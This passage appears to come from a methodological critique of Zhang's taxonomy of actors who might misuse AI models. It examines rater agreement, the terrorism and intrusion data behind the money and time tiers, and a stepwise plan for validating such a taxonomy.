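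*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) presents a taxonomy of faulty AI evaluations. One outside engineer used it to label 20 incidents and agreed with the author on every one. The paper calls this strong evidence that the six categories are unambiguous. That overstates the result, because 20 matches out of 20 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true agreement rate as low as 86%. A second engineer might also have read the definitions differently. Still, the test needed few resources and was well designed, since the engineer saw only the definitions and the incidents, without worked examples or discussion.

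Raters' backgrounds also affect how much they agree. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three members of the research team tagged five AI security incidents. They disagreed most about the type of harm, a subject on which two of them knew much less than the third, and concluded that raters needed guidelines. CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy was designed partly to reduce variation between annotators, but according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), this remained a challenge in practice.

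Two larger studies have procedures worth copying. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) measured agreement on a random 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children before the raters discussed their differences. Agreement measured after discussion mostly shows that colleagues can compromise. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compared how two people and a language model classified 300 records using the same instructions. An organisation that wants a model to do most of its classifying should run this kind of check first.

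### Testing coverage, discrimination and prediction

An organisation can test a taxonomy's coverage by classifying recorded cases of misuse. For example, the attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls was active for over five weeks (T4 in Zhang's scheme) and was an individual or small group (C1 or C2). The financial tier has to stay blank because AWS did not estimate the attacker's budget. This blank reflects missing evidence, not a fault in the taxonomy, so raters should record "unknown" separately from "fits nowhere".

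They also need a rule for what counts as one case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists open questions about when an incident begins and ends and whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. If each firewall counted as a separate case, a scheme that fitted this one attacker would appear to cover hundreds of cases.

A taxonomy can easily cover every case by including a category called "other" or by putting almost everyone in one tier. The organisation should therefore report how many cases fell into each tier.

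Discrimination is much more expensive to test. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10% to 40% for people in one tier, an uplift of 30 points, and from 60% to 70% for people in the next, an uplift of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in uplift, researchers would need about 150 people with the model and 150 without it in each tier. That is 600 in all, more than took part in Amazon's trial of attack planning. A smaller trial that found no difference would be weak evidence for merging the tiers.

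Evaluators can test some tiers without recruiting anyone, for example by running the same automated cyber task on budgets of $500 and $5,000 and seeing whether the results differ. The AI Security Institute found that larger token budgets improve performance, which suggests that the results will often differ.

To test a taxonomy's predictions, the organisation writes down which profiles it expects to see and compares them with the cases recorded over the next year. Suppose it names five profiles, and 12 of the year's 20 recorded cases match one of them. If the previous year's five most common profiles would have matched 13, the forecast added nothing.

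This test is hard to interpret because investigators see only the attackers they catch, and because a developer that correctly predicts a type of misuse may prevent it, which makes the prediction look like a false alarm. Biological attacks are also so rare that a forecast about them could go untested for decades, so for now prediction is mainly useful for testing taxonomies of cyber misuse.

### Zhang's own validation

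Zhang concluded that the six-attribute taxonomy met all 13 of Nickerson and colleagues' stopping conditions, but made every judgement alone. The paper, which began as a master's project, reports no independent raters and no trial of the taxonomy in an evaluation, and its two complete profiles are invented.

Several of the conditions are too easy to meet. One requires every combination of tiers to be unique, which is true of any grid whose rows and columns have different labels. Three others concern whether the last round of work changed anything. Zhang reviewed the taxonomy again and found nothing to change, which shows only that its author was satisfied with it.

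Other conditions are harder to meet, and Zhang's case for having met them is weaker. The builder should have examined all the threat actors being classified or a representative sample of them. Zhang treats a review of the literature on threats as meeting this condition, but that is not a sample of actors. Tiers should also not overlap. Zhang defines organisational capacity by both size and structure, so a group of eight people with clearly defined roles is C2 by size and C3 by structure.

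Zhang also considers the taxonomy comprehensive because it classifies every kind of actor named in companies' safety frameworks. Outsiders could test this by asking raters to classify the phrases in Zhang's survey. Raters would have to leave most of the six attributes blank for "low to medium resourced actors", although mainly because Google DeepMind's wording is vague.

The mismatched ratings in the two invented profiles suggest that the taxonomy may be unreliable. If the person who wrote the definitions applies them inconsistently, other people probably will too.

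None of this makes the attributes wrong, but somebody still has to put them through the four tests.

### What data support the tiers?

Zhang used data on real attackers to set the tiers for money and time. The tiers for technical sophistication, domain knowledge and infrastructure are based mainly on theories and earlier classification schemes. Those for organisational capacity draw on a typology that its author applied to 254 cases from a terrorism database.

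#### Money

Zhang's main source for the financial tiers is Oftedal's *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (2015), which estimates what 40 cells spent on plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. The last column of the table shows where the estimates fall in Zhang's tiers.

| Cost of the plot | Number of plots | Zhang's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted before any spending | 3 | F1 by default |
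| Under $1,000 | 7 | F1 |
| $1,000 to $20,000 | 25 | F2 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 | F2 or higher |
| Not possible to estimate | 2 | Unknown |

These data support a boundary somewhere near $1,000, but they provide almost no evidence about the boundaries at $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Zhang relied on individual cases and current prices for those. The cases include the attacks of 11 September 2001, at about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, at about $69 million. Zhang describes the top tier as preliminary.

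The sample is also limited, because Oftedal chose the 40 best-documented of 110 cells and counted the costs of disrupted plots only up to their disruption. Conventional attacks may be a poor guide to CBRN misuse, too. The leader of one thwarted 2004 plot estimated that a dirty bomb would cost about $128,000, which is F3.

More fundamentally, Oftedal measured what attackers spent, whereas Zhang's attribute is the money an actor has available. Some of the attackers used weapons that cost as little as $3, which does not show whether they had $100 or $50,000 in the bank. An AI developer would want to know, because the savings could pay for many more attempts with a model.

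#### Planning time

Zhang based the time tiers for CBRN misuse on *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, a study by Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues of terrorism in the United States from 1980 to 2016. The study had usable dates for 272 of 563 terrorist incidents. Zhang describes the data as 272 of 1,360 cases, but 1,360 is the number of court cases in the database.

Zhang also misread how long the plots took, writing that the middle half ran from 20 to about 95 days. Smith and colleagues divided planning times into quarters of 0–20, 21–95, 96–285 and more than 285 days, so the middle half extends to about 285 days. Zhang writes that about 5% of cases involved less than a day of planning, but that figure matches the share of preparatory *acts* that took place on the day of an attack. A plot with months of preparation could include several such acts.

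Almost half of the plots took longer than 95 days, not a quarter, as Zhang's reading implies. Among plots with the most sophisticated weapons, 72% took longer than 95 days and only 6% took 20 days or less. That group includes biological weapons, but also projectile weapons and aircraft. An organisation worried about biological misuse should probably treat several months of preparation as normal.

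Planning time also varied with ideology. Half of the plots by environmental extremists took 20 days or less, while 56% of those by far-left groups took more than 285 days. A single distribution for all terrorists hides these differences. None of the plotters used an AI model to speed up their planning.

These corrections don't require changing the tiers, because a week, a month and six months are convenient boundaries whatever the distribution. But an evaluator who used Zhang's figures to choose a typical time limit would set it too low.

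#### Dwell time

For cyberattacks, Zhang used dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects the intrusion. Among the incidents that Google's security company Mandiant investigated, the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026).

Dwell time is a poor stand-in for an attacker's patience. It runs from when the attacker gets in to when the defender notices, so it leaves out the time spent studying the target and preparing tools, and it depends on how good the defender is. Suppose a spy spends five months preparing an intrusion meant to last for years, and an administrator spots it on the third day. The dwell time is three days, which would be T2. But Zhang's definition includes preparation, so the spy has already reached T4 and planned to go far beyond it.

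Another reason ransomware gangs have short dwell times is that they reveal themselves when they demand payment. Mandiant observed that criminal groups aimed for immediate impact, while sophisticated spies aimed to stay hidden. The median dwell time therefore also depends on how many of each an investigator happens to see.

For example, Mandiant (2026) links the latest increase to a subset of intruders who stayed undetected for longer, often in network-edge devices that lack the usual monitoring. These intruders may have been no more patient than before, and may simply have found places where they were harder to detect.

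Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism and intrusion data cover different phases of an attack, and treats both as rough proxies. That is fair, but better evidence on cyberattacks would have to cover preparation as well. Investigators could sometimes reconstruct this from the dates when attackers registered websites, rented servers or first wrote their tools.

### An affordable validation plan

The costs below are rough guesses for an organisation that already has a draft taxonomy.

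| Step | Likely cost | Reason to revise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Two colleagues separately rate 20 descriptions | Half a day each | Disagreements cluster at one boundary |
| 2. Write a dated forecast of next year's cases | An afternoon, plus a day to score it | It does no better than repeating last year's pattern |
| 3. Classify about 30 public cases | A week | Many cases fit nowhere, or most fit one tier |
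| 4. Ask outsiders to rate new descriptions with the revised rules | One or two weeks, plus fees | Agreement is much lower than among colleagues |
| 5. Run an automated test at two or three budgets | A few thousand dollars | Results barely change between financial tiers |
| 6. Compare people from two neighbouring tiers in an uplift trial | Hundreds of participants | A large trial finds the same uplift in both |

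For the first step, the 20 descriptions should include many actors that are hard to classify. A set made up mostly of easy cases, such as a state laboratory or a teenager with a chatbot, would produce a misleadingly high kappa. The raters should write down their reasons and repeat a few of the ratings some months later to check whether their own judgments are consistent.

The fourth step needs new descriptions as well as new raters. Otherwise, the organisation would test its rules on the same cases it used to fix them.

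The organisation should decide beforehand what result would make it change the taxonomy. No single kappa threshold is right for every purpose. A company that can restrict its model later might accept moderate agreement, while one about to release an open-weight model should want higher agreement, at least on the attributes that determine which tests it runs.

If raters can't separate P2 from P3 after two attempts, and the model seems to help both equally, merging them would be simpler than improving their wording.

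Few organisations could pay for the sixth step alone. An organisation that already plans an uplift trial could recruit from two neighbouring tiers instead of one, for example biology students and recent biology graduates. Its own results would probably be inconclusive, but several organisations that used the same tasks and tier definitions could pool their results until they had enough participants.
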